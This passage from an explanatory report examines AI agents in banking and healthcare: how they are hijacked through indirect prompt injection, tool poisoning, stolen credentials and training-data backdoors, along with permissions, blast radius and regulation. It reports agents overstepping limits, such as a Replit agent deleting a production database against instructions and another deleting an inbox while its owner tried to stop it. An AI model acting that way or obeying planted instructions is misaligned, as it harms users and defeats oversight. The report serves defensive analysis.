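# Autonomous agents in finance, healthcare and identity services, and the damage a hijacked agent can do

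## What an agent is, what it is permitted to do, and how it is hijacked

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, for example to query a database, make a payment or send an email, with little or no human approval of each step. Banks, hospitals and identity-checking services have begun to give agents passwords and keys, and to let them help decide who can access money, records and accounts. An outsider who hijacks an agent can use whatever access it has. Security engineers call the extent of the possible damage the agent's blast radius. The risk depends on how easily an outsider can hijack the agent and on how much its owner has allowed it to do.

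### How an agent works

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act on its answers. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that can write a travel plan, while an agent checks the weather, buys the tickets and books the hotel. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* lists four components of an agent. A model makes the decisions. Tools connect it to web search, databases, file systems and other companies' software. Memory gives it up-to-date information that its training did not contain. An orchestration layer runs the loop that connects the other components.

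In a typical turn of the loop, the orchestration software assembles a text for the model, containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results so far. The model replies with the name of a tool and the values to send to it. The software calls the tool, attaching a credential (a password, key or token that proves to a system who is asking), and adds the result to the text. The loop repeats until the model reaches the goal or a stopping point.

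Much of the trouble starts because the model receives everything as one stream of text, whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. The payment system or records database the agent calls then receives a valid credential and a request, with no indication of why the model made the request.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. A correct password authenticates a bank clerk but does not by itself authorise the clerk to approve a loan. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction for agents. It puts identification before both, because a system that cannot tell agents from humans cannot apply separate rules to agents.

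An access decision determines who may log in, see a record, regain an account, move money or receive a service. Examples include letting a locked-out person back into an Instagram account and releasing a payment. An agent may request access, or it may decide on a company's behalf whether to grant it. When the agent decides, a mistake can give access to the wrong person.

Agents get their permissions in two main ways. An agent may have its own identity, an account in the company's directory to which an administrator has assigned rights directly. Or it may have delegated access and act with a particular user's permissions. Microsoft's *Agent identity* describes how delegation works. The user logs in to an application, which passes the user's token to the agent service. The service exchanges that token for a new one that carries both the agent's identity and the user's delegated permissions.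 The agent can then open only what the user may open and has agreed to share.

How much a hijacker can reach depends on whether the agent uses access delegated by a user or has its own identity. Delegated access exposes one person's rights at a time, although those rights may be extensive if the person is, for example, a finance director. An agent with its own identity that answers questions for all of a hospital's patients may always have rights over all their records, whoever is using it.

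Instead of using either arrangement, people commonly give an agent their own password, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the institute's identity specialists. The bank may then be unable to tell whether the customer or the agent made a transfer, even from its logs. NIST considers this most harmful for financial transactions and health information, because both depend on being able to prove who did what.

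The standard remedy for excessive permissions is least privilege, the rule that an identity gets only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The rule works best when those permissions can be listed in advance. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply it to an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and NIST has no finished answer. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, still lists it as soliciting comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI there stands for "super intelligence").

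Even a narrow permission can be misused. *SoK*, a survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of an agent that can use the same permission to read email to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links. It therefore helps to consider an agent's reach, which is everything it can read, change or trigger with its permissions, directly or through other systems and agents. The reach of an agent with permission to read one mailbox extends to every account whose password someone can reset through that mailbox.

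### Routes to a hijacked agent

An agent is hijacked when an outsider makes it serve the outsider's purposes while it keeps its legitimate permissions. The method researchers discuss most is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text as an instruction although the text's author has no right to instruct it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into a conversation with the agent, as any customer of a support agent could. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in an email, document or web page that the agent reads while working, so the attacker doesn't need an account with the company.

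NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses "agent hijacking" only for indirect hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the problem to the design of current agents, which generally combine the developer's trusted instructions with outside data in a single input. An attacker only has to produce something that looks like ordinary material for the task.

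Developers have tried to add the missing boundary between instructions and data by training models to give priority to instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, marking the data as data, and running detectors for suspicious text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), objects that these methods all impose a distinction on a technology that does not itself make it. SQL injection is an older attack in which a stranger's input to a web form runs as part of a database command. Programmers can fix it properly by sending the command and the data separately. As The Record reported, the NCSC thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix.

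An attacker who steals an agent's credential does not need to manipulate the model. Many tokens and keys work for whoever presents them, and NIST notes that they are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. The thief can then use the agent's permissions, and the systems that accept the credential cannot distinguish the thief from the agent. One theft can also expose many agents. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) examined Microsoft's directory service, where companies create agent identities from a template called a blueprint. The blueprint holds the login credentials and the individual identities hold the permissions, so a compromise of the blueprint's credentials may affect every agent created from it.

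The last route is through the agent's tools and suppliers. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic proposed in November 2024. Each tool comes with a description of what it does, which enters the model's input like any other text. Someone who tampers with the description, at the company or at the supplier, can plant an instruction in it, an attack that Shi and colleagues discuss as tool poisoning. Another agent's reply can also contain such an instruction. Kong and colleagues tried attacks on the Model Context Protocol and on Google's A2A, which agents use to communicate with each other, and found that they could do severe damage with little effort.

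### The confused deputy

Computer scientists named the underlying problem long before language models. A program is a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its legitimate authority on their behalf, though they lack that authority themselves. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time.

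Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so the company had given it permission to write in the directory where they were kept. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file named it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

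Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from both its owner and its user but could not indicate which it was using for a given request. Checking file names would not have solved this, because customers sometimes had good reason to write to unusual places. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, a customer would have had to supply a capability for that file, and no customer had one.

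The NCSC recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The comparison fits well up to a point, because an agent, like Hardy's compiler, holds its owner's authority while doing things for other people. But the identity of the compiler's user was never in doubt, whereas an agent that reads a planted email may treat the email's author as someone entitled to give it orders. Keeping better track of who owns which file does not prevent that mistake. Capabilities can still limit the damage, because an agent cannot use authority it does not have.

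### Three events that news reports mix up

Reports of "AI agent attacks" cover at least three kinds of event, and permissions matter very differently in each. In the first, an attacker hijacks someone else's agent. In CAISI's tests, an agent frequently obeyed planted instructions to do things like send a user's files to a stranger. In the second, an agent exceeds its instructions with no attacker involved. NIST describes the danger that an agent with broad access could delete an entire dataset while pursuing the goal its owner set. In the third, a criminal uses their own agent to break into systems, as in the theft of over 600,000 card records reported in September 2026.

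The attacker behind that theft ran the agents directly, though it is easy to mistake the theft for a hijacking. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, reconstructed the campaign for the security firm Gambit from a server the attacker had used. Between 10 and 15 September alone, the attacker launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, at least 600,000 unexpired cards came from two companies, and 79% of them belonged to US cardholders. Three open-source agent programs did nearly all the work. The attacker typed only a few short prompts per target, and a completed scan cost $25.46 on average. Sela's evidence includes stolen data on the server and compromises that Gambit confirmed on live websites. Some also comes from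 the attacker's logs and the agents' own reports of success, which Gambit trusted because the substantial part it could check was accurate.

A second case followed in November. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes an exposed attacker server from which two of the same programs breached three payment processors and stole 737,793 cards.

The agents in the September thefts belonged to the thief. No retailer had given them any permissions, and the attack that Sela documents in most detail began with a flaw in an ordinary web page. Removing every permission from the retailers' own agents would not have stopped that attack. The permissions an owner grants largely determine how much damage an agent can do if it is hijacked or runs out of control by itself. Least privilege therefore helps in both cases, while a filter for planted instructions helps only against hijacking.

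### Where "blast radius" comes from

Cloud engineers used the term "blast radius" for accidental failures before anyone applied it to agents. *Millions of Tiny Databases* (Brooker, Chen and Ping, 2020) describes its use at Amazon Web Services, where engineers try to make failures rare and short and also to reduce the number of resources and customers that each one affects.

Their motivating case was an outage on 21 April 2011, when a botched network change cut off 13% of the storage volumes in one of Amazon's zones. The affected volumes all relied on the same central system to arrange new copies of their data. The load overwhelmed that system, and the trouble spread to customers across the region. The engineers then built a new database out of many small, independent cells, each serving a small subset of clients, so that losing a cell would affect only the clients it served. AWS's *What is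 a cell-based architecture?* compares this approach to the bulkheads that keep a breach in a ship's hull from flooding the whole ship.

The term has since been applied to agents. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published guidance on adopting agents (CISA, 2026). *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*, a commentary on that guidance, lists "isolation and segmentation by blast radius" among its recommendations, with high-risk agents in their own domains.

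An agent's blast radius is the extent of the damage that one compromise can cause. It depends mainly on what the agent can reach, but also on how fast it acts, how long the compromise goes unnoticed and whether the agent's actions can be reversed. There is no standard unit, so one study may count records and another dollars or affected institutions, and their figures may not be comparable. The estimate also changes when the cause is an attack rather than an accident, because a botched network change damages whatever is in its path, whereas an attacker can search what the agent can reach and choose the most valuable target.

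### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop has a customer service agent that can issue refunds. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. To resolve the complaint, the agent needs to read one order and make one refund of up to $40 to the card used for the purchase.

Now suppose the developer connected the agent to the payment system with an ordinary key, which is often the quickest way to get it running. NIST points out that such keys give broad access with no finer limits. The key might let the agent refund any order, with no limit on the number of refunds. If the shop has 50,000 refundable orders averaging $60, the agent could refund $3 million when its task requires only $40. The amount a thief could keep depends on where the payment system can send the money. If it returns money only to the card that paid, the thief could collect refunds only on their own purchases, and the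 rest would go to other customers. If the key also allows payment to a new card, the thief could take all of it.

The developer has probably told the agent, in its standing instructions, never to refund more than the customer paid. Unlike a permission, that instruction is only text in the model's input, and a prompt injection can lead the model to disregard it. The shop also can't count on proving beforehand that the agent will behave. Shi and colleagues show that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will stay within its permissions. Their proof uses an agent that simulates another program and performs a forbidden deletion only if that program eventually stops. A checker that could judge every such agent would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no general method can answer. The same limit applies to ordinary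 software, though, and a payment system can still refuse an excessive refund without having predicted it.

So the limit has to be set in the payment system or in the token. Delegated access partly helps, because an agent using the customer's own login can see only that customer's orders. But customers have no right to pay themselves refunds, so that authority has to come from the shop, and the agent then acts with authority from two sources, much as Hardy's compiler did. Rich Authorization Requests, a newer standard that NIST mentions, could narrow the shop's share of that authority by letting a token carry detailed conditions, such as this order, this card and no more than $40. Other software would have to look up the order and request that token before the agent could pay out anything, and somebody at the shop would have to build that software.

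## Four views on how much authority agents should hold

The shop in the refund example owns its agent and can choose what the agent may do. A bank often lacks that control because customers have started using their own passwords to log in agents built by other companies. Much of the public argument about agents' authority concerns this situation at banks, though hospitals and government agencies face versions of it too.

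Supporters of delegation think customers may delegate to an agent anything they may do themselves. Supporters of enforced limits want agents to act, but only within limits that identity and permission systems enforce. Many banks prefer to block outside agents, or give them read-only access, until the bank can tell an authorised agent from a hijacked one. Others think limits at each institution will not be enough while many institutions depend on the same models and suppliers. Several of the executives quoted below combine parts of two of these views.

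### Customers may delegate what they may do themselves

Supporters of delegation argue that customers should be able to choose an autonomous agent to act for them, just as they can choose a relative. A bank honours a power of attorney without asking whether the relative who holds it is good with money, and supporters say it should not vet a customer's agent either.

US law partly supports advocates of customers' rights over their data. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires banks, subject to regulators' rules, to give consumers their own account data on request. The Act counts an agent or representative acting for a person as a consumer, though its drafters can't have had language models in mind. Section 1033 covers only information, so these advocates can use it to argue that an agent may look at an account, but they need another argument for letting the agent make a payment.

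Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has given the broadest defence of accepting some harm in return for AI's benefits. He told Politico in October 2026 that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this ..." (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). He would turn down a guarantee of no major hacks, scams or misuse if it meant severe restrictions on access, because he expects people to do far more good than bad with AI. He also counted exclusion as a harm in itself, since people without access would lose power and control over their own future. He did not extend this argument to catastrophic risks, limiting it to "bounded risks" and "risks that we understand".

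Altman was asked how OpenAI and its rival Anthropic differ on regulation, so applying his answer to bank accounts is an extrapolation. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the "completely unacceptable trade-off" he rejected was one laboratory keeping the technology and sharing out the gains. Anthropic replied that its proposed rules apply only to the most advanced models. A bank's $200 daily cap on an agent's payments is much milder than either that arrangement or Anthropic's rules. Altman's own test gives the bank a reason to set such a cap, because it is one way to limit an open-ended risk.

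An agent can benefit a bank customer simply by earning them more interest. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the asset manager Apollo, warned in September 2026 that agents could continuously compare interest rates and move idle money to wherever it earns more. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 gives Apollo's figures in *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026). The average US current account pays about 0.1% a year, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3% to 5%. A customer with $10,000 would earn $10 a year at the average rate and $330 to $500 at the higher rates.

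Sløk meant this as a warning to banks, which use those cheap deposits to make loans. Charles Scharf, the head of Wells Fargo, thought the worry completely overblown, since customers who want a better rate can already find one online and switch quickly. If Scharf is right, the agent saves the customer only a little effort. If Sløk is right, a bank that stops agents from moving money is also protecting its cheapest source of funds, and supporters of delegation can fairly ask how much that influences the decision. The banks cite security, and they can have a real security problem as well as a commercial motive.

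Delegation works only if somebody is responsible for the losses, and who that should be is unsettled. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, opposes outside agents but has said that a customer who authorises one must take responsibility for that choice. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) makes the similar point that a transaction cannot count as unauthorised if the customer shared the password. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, instead focused on developers, telling a House committee in September that AI laboratories should get no immunity and that the best way to ensure safety is to hold developers responsible for their products. No federal law yet fully sets out what the developer, the deploying company and the user would each owe.

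Hijacking is the hardest case for Dimon's rule because the customer chose the agent but not the transfer. A person who gives a relative power of attorney at least knows something about the relative, but the customer had no practical way to judge how easily a planted email could redirect the agent.

### Agents should act within enforced limits

NIST treats security as a condition for giving agents real work, because it worries that people will not use agents they can't trust. Its AI centre, CAISI, launched a programme to address this on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* argues that agents are useful only if they can work with outside systems and internal data. Without confidence in their reliability and common ways for them to connect, it says, the result may be "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption".

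The programme has three parts, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes:

- NIST holds technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards, so that it can write voluntary guidelines for the industry to build on. It also represents the United States in international standards bodies.
- With the National Science Foundation, it supports open protocols through which agents from different companies can connect, and pays attention to the security of the open-source software behind them.
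- It does research on how agents can prove who they are to people and to each other, and develops security tests whose results could help buyers compare products.

CAISI asked for information on agent security by 9 March, and NIST's information technology laboratory took comments on its identity and authorisation paper until 2 April. From April, CAISI planned to hold sessions on barriers to adoption in particular sectors. All of this work produces only advice, which banks and the companies that build agents may ignore. The initiative is also openly promotional, and its stated aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". That does not make the standards weak, but an institution deciding whether to use agents at all should know that NIST wants it to use them.

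Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute makes the same case with more urgency in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (2026). He argues that federal agencies could gain a great deal from agents but are holding back for legitimate security reasons. He wants security standards for model developers, clear guidance for institutions that deploy agents, and government funding for reliability research.

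Two of his examples show why supporters of this view insist on limits that the agent can't override. In July 2025 an agent belonging to the start-up Replit deleted a live production database although the user had told it not to. Later an agent began deleting the entire inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence division, and kept going despite her repeated attempts to stop it. By her account she had to run to her computer to shut it down. Nobody had hijacked either agent, and both would have failed harmlessly if they had lacked permission to delete, however they interpreted their instructions.

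In health care, most of the people asking for limits work in security. Jaren Day, who leads cybersecurity work at the research firm KLAS, says in *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) that organisations need to know what agents can access, what they may do and who is monitoring them. Sean Kelly, an emergency physician and executive at the security company Imprivata, wants hospitals to consider a "moat of credentials", which he calls "almost a case of guilty until proven innocent". Under this approach, an agent could do a given task only for a specified time.

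A bank that blocks agents could have used the same phrase, but Kelly would let the agent in with a credential that expires. Suppose a hospital agent needs one patient's record for ten minutes to prepare a discharge letter. Its credential would open only that record and only for those ten minutes, so someone who hijacked the agent in that time would get one record, and someone who stole the credential an hour later would get nothing. Kelly's company, Imprivata, sells access security and stands to gain from his advice, though least privilege was standard advice well before anyone applied it to agents.

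The brokerage Charles Schwab plans to build something close to this for its customers. It blocks unauthorised agents that try to log in as a client. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, says he objects to outside agents that use a client's credentials and run inside Schwab's systems without its control, not to AI itself. 财联社 reports that the company intends to offer controlled access through the Model Context Protocol. An outside model could fetch account balances and investment research but not make transfers.

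An agent logged in with the customer's password can do anything the customer can do online, but an agent that connects through Schwab's controlled access point can use only the tools Schwab provides there. If Schwab provides no transfer tool, a hijacker can't use the agent to transfer money. This protection works only if the agent doesn't also have the customer's password.

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to take part in the authorisation before money leaves an account. The agent could then find the bill, fill in the amount and prepare the payment, but a hijacker would still need the customer to authorise it.

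This approach is weak because somebody has to set the limits in advance, and NIST's own concept paper leaves open how to do that. Tighter limits reduce the damage a hijacker can do but also make the agent less useful. Schwab avoided the problem by excluding transfers altogether, so its position is close to that of the banks that allow read-only access.

### Block agents, or let them only read

The banks block agents mainly because they don't know whom they are dealing with. One bank executive told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that banks struggle to tell agents apart and to determine whether a customer authorised an agent or it got into the account some other way. Many banks cannot work out whether an agent's activity follows the customer's wishes. Mills' sources also described agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act on their own.

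In most of the cases Mills describes, the customer had given the agent permission and a password. The agent was "unauthorised" because most banks require people to log in to their own accounts. A supporter of delegation can argue that the bank is overruling its customer. The bank can answer that its only evidence of permission is the customer's password, which a thief's agent would also present.

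*Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports a similar concern from two industry leaders, who said that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software that acts as the customer. Even an agent the customer authorised can cause problems. *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026) argues that an agent may take an unexpected step towards its goal and create a vulnerability that is hard to spot at the time. If the agent keeps working in the bank's systems, the problems can compound.

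Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, reports that JPMorgan blocks outside agents, such as Meta's Muse, from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them. Dimon said that letting in any outside agent would be "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", and that there could be thousands of rogue agents. The comparison with a power of attorney leaves out this problem of scale. A bank can investigate one dishonest relative, but it has much less chance of investigating thousands of agents that all act within the same hour.

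The best argument for blocking agents is that wrongly keeping them out does less harm than wrongly letting them in, and is easier to reverse. If a bank blocks agents for a year and they turn out to be safe, customers have lost a year of convenience and some interest, and the bank can lift the block whenever it likes. Some of the money may be gone for good if the bank lets agents in and they turn out to be easy to hijack. Bank executives mostly describe their restrictions as provisional. Several told Mills that customers will want agents and that banks must find a middle ground, but that the risks of being too permissive are currently too high.

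Most banks have settled on read-only access as a middle ground, or are moving towards it. Banks have long let budgeting programs such as Quicken see a customer's accounts. An agent with read-only access can tell a customer that her savings earn almost nothing, and she can move the money herself.

The approach has two weaknesses. First, a bank can block only the agents it recognises, and banks complain that they often can't recognise them. Wurster, who gets a daily report of blocked agents, told analysts that there are not many, and he thinks this is because people aren't using agents that way in their financial lives. Morgan Stanley, which also blocks outside agents, says it has seen no rogue ones. But a count of blocked agents leaves out every agent that the bank took for a person, so the problem could be small, or many agents could be passing for their owners. Second, a ban may make detection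 harder, because an agent has no reason to identify itself to a bank that will turn it away, whereas an official entrance like Schwab's gives it one.

The other weakness of read-only access is that reading can do harm, as with the password reset links in a mailbox. Bettelheim recounts a 2024 case at a hospital in Ontario, Canada, where a meeting assistant joined a gathering of physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked there. Nobody had hijacked the assistant, and it changed no records. Read-only access removes less of the risk for a hospital than for a bank, because a hospital's patients may care more about secrecy than about money.

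### Limits at each institution are not enough

The fourth view is that agents' authority should be judged across institutions. The other three, delegation, limits and blocking, all concern one institution at a time. If hundreds of banks run agents on the same model, or store their agents' credentials with the same supplier, one compromise may reach all of them, even if each bank has set sensible permissions. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the Amazon outage of 2011 was a small example.

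Suppose 100 banks each have a 1% chance per year of a compromised agent that costs the bank $10 million. The expected loss for the whole group is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks are hit in the same year is about one in 300. Now suppose that all the compromises would come through one shared supplier. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but it now comes from a 1% chance that all 100 banks lose $10 million each, $1 billion in total. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases. The difference appears only in the group's combined losses, which is why this argument appeals to regulators more than to banks.

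The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, has made part of this argument, warning since 2024 about reliance on a small number of AI suppliers. Its warning is about AI in finance generally. The further claim that limits on agents' permissions at each bank would therefore fall short is an inference from that warning.

Mahmood writes mainly about government and defence, but he describes one way an agent could be hijacked. An attacker who plants manipulated documents in a model's training data can give the model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave only under conditions the attacker chooses. Everyone who uses the model then gets the backdoor too. Researchers showed in October 2025 that 250 such documents were enough for models with up to 13 billion parameters, and the number did not appear to grow with the size of the model.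 In another case, a lone researcher cheaply planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 by changing text in public code repositories.

To steal through a backdoor, an attacker still has to get the trigger in front of an agent at each bank, and the agent still needs permission to do something harmful. On this view, limits at each bank still matter because they determine how much the attacker gets from every institution reached. But they cannot prevent losses from hitting many banks at once. To address that risk, Mahmood's proposals target AI developers. They include minimum security standards for all large developers, protection for whistleblowers who report weaknesses, and exercises in which government specialists attack a developer's systems to find the flaws first.

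This leaves a hospital or bank with little guidance on what its own agent should be allowed to do. It can reduce its exposure to a shared failure by avoiding the supplier everyone else uses, but the alternative may be a worse model or a less secure supplier, which would make its own agent more likely to fail.

### Where the views agree

Nobody quoted here wants agents to have unlimited authority, and hardly anyone expects to keep them out permanently. Altman rules out catastrophic risks. Dimon says JPMorgan is developing tools to handle the risk of autonomous agents, and other bank executives expect their customers to want agents.

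NIST and the banks also agree that sharing a password is a bad way to give an agent access. Supporters of delegation have reason to agree too, because a customer whose agent has its own identity can show afterwards which payments the agent made. That would help in a dispute with a bank that holds customers responsible for their agents.

### The questions that divide them

Most of the remaining disagreement comes down to five questions of fact.

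1. How much authority do agents already have? If they mostly read and draft, a bank loses little by blocking them, and NIST has time to finish its standards. If many already move money or change records, a ban comes late and enforced limits become urgent, starting with a list of the agents in use. The signs differ by sector. Schwab reports few blocked agents, while 72% of health industry leaders in Imprivata's survey said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. Wide authority with few losses would be the best evidence for delegation.

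2. How likely is hijacking? If it is rare and difficult, the case for delegation is strong, because the benefits come every day and the losses seldom. If it is easy, the choice is between blocking and enforced limits. A low success rate may mislead here, because attackers can try again. An attack that works once in 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of working at least once if the attacker makes 100 of them.

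3. Do permissions and monitoring contain a hijacked agent? Supporters of limits and supporters of blocking part mainly on this. If a hijacked agent can do only small, reversible harm before someone stops it, enforced limits win, and customers can safely delegate a good deal within them. If it can do serious harm using only the permissions its job requires, or faster than anyone can react, then the banks are right to withhold the power to act. If it can do serious harm just by reading, read-only access fails as well.

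4. Does the damage spread between institutions? If compromises stay where they start, each bank or hospital can settle the matter for itself, and a bad choice hurts mainly that institution and its customers. If they spread through shared models, suppliers or credential stores, regulators have to be involved, even where every institution has chosen well. It is not enough to show that many banks use the same supplier. The evidence has to show that a compromise of the supplier would give an attacker something to use at each bank.

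5. Can anyone estimate the loss well enough to decide by? Altman's willingness to accept "risks that we understand" presupposes that someone can. With a sound estimate of the expected annual loss, which is the average number of incidents a year multiplied by the average loss per incident, a bank could weigh the harm against the benefits, and an insurer could price it. That would help delegation most. If the estimates are poor, blocking gains as a precaution, and so do hard caps, because a cap of $200 a day limits what an agent can take from an account in a day even if nobody knows how often hijackings occur. Shared failures are the hardest to estimate, since they may be too rare to leave a record from which to work out an average.

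## Agents in banking and payments

A bank's own agents work inside its systems with permissions the bank has chosen, while customers' agents connect from outside, often with the customer's password. Since September 2026, banks have talked a great deal about customers' agents and much less about their own, even though a bank's agent may be able to reach many customers' accounts at once.

### Agents that banks run themselves

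About half of financial firms are at least trying out agents. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, draws on a survey of 352 financial firms and 276 AI suppliers and regulators. Among the financial firms, 29% were piloting agents and another 23% had moved beyond pilots. Adoption was higher among fintechs (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%). Slightly more than half of the firms spent under $100,000 a year on AI, so the results probably fit small lenders and payment start-ups better than large banks such as JPMorgan.

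The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, got higher numbers. According to CIO Dive, it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms, or about 58% of all the firms, gave their agents autonomy. How much these figures mean depends on what each firm calls an agent and what it calls autonomy.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of firms used AI. Only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. A further 55% involved some automated decision-making, and about a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system decided routine cases and left critical or ambiguous ones to a person. Most of the models did work that affected few customers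 or mattered little to the business. These figures are now old, and the Bank and the FCA are working on a new survey, according to the British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

An agent's autonomy is also a poor guide to how much it is authorised to do. An agent that sorts incoming post without asking anyone is fully autonomous and nearly harmless, while one that needs approval for every step may still be able to read every customer's file. The Cambridge survey at least shows where firms apply AI. Some 74% had reached the pilot stage or beyond in customer support, 57% in fraud detection and 54% in credit risk modelling. But those figures include ordinary statistical models, which have scored loans and card payments for decades, so they don't show that agents approve loans.

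Named examples are scarce, but one of the clearest is BNY, a New York bank that holds and moves assets for other institutions. In 2025 it told the Wall Street Journal about dozens of "digital employees" with their own company logins and human managers. One type validates payment instructions. Another finds weaknesses in the bank's code and writes fixes for a manager to approve. BNY assigns each agent to a particular team to limit its access to data. Because the agents use their own identities rather than access delegated by a user, the bank can distinguish an agent's actions from a clerk's in its logs. How much a hijacker could do with a payment agent depends mostly on whether the agent's approval is enough to release a payment or is one of several checks.

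Goldman Sachs's chief information officer told CNBC in February 2026 that the bank was developing agents with Anthropic to account for trades and vet new clients. Vetting determines who gets an account. An agent that only collects the documents and drafts a summary has much less authority than one that can open the account, although a misleading summary may still sway the person who decides.

The same difference matters in fraud and money-laundering investigations. A monitoring system flags a payment, an investigator gathers records about the customer, and somebody closes the alert or escalates it. Gathering records requires broad read access. Closing alerts requires much less data, but permission to close them would be more useful to a money launderer.

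The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits lenders from refusing a loan by automated means alone. There are exceptions, such as when the applicant has consented, but even then the applicant can usually demand that a person review the decision. US federal law has no equivalent general rule, but it requires lenders to give applicants the reasons for a refusal, whether a person or software made the decision.

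### What supervisors ask of banks

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The new guidance would have been the most natural place to cover agents, but a footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to use their own risk management to work out suitable controls for such systems. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, though the agencies can still act against unsafe practices.

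The new guidance also replaced a 2021 statement on the models banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering law. The guidance covers a statistical model that scores a payment as suspicious, but not an agent that reads the score, investigates the customer and recommends closing the alert, even though the agent is closer to the decision.

Federal banking agencies have promised to ask for information on banks' use of agents "in the near future", according to Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk*. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general instead want Congress to bring agents under federal guidance.

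Examiners have meanwhile started asking questions without waiting for guidance. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that AI had become part of routine bank examinations. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 regulates your models, not your AI agents* groups the questions under three concerns:

- whether an AI system can get at data outside its authorised scope
- whether the bank can shut down a system that behaves unexpectedly
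- whether suppliers and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards

These are sensible questions to ask about a hijacked agent, though CIMCON has an interest in making them sound pressing because it sells to banks that have to answer them. A bank can answer the first by listing the agent's permissions, without predicting what the model will do.

By October three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking about advanced models in particular. According to unnamed people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), the questions covered Chinese-developed technology, agents in cyber defence, and whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The background to this scrutiny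 included a hack on South Korean banks. The security firm CrowdStrike said the attacker had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. These were the attacker's own tools, as in the September card thefts.

Smaller US banks can expect similar questions from their states, whose agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions, document requests and risk tiers that the agencies' umbrella group published for examiners in September.

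Britain is relying on rules it already has. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that the regulator would apply the senior managers regime, which makes named executives answerable for their part of the business, and the consumer duty, which requires firms to put customers' interests first (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, The Star, 2025). A bank executive is therefore still responsible when an agent makes the decision.

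### The restrictions of October 2026

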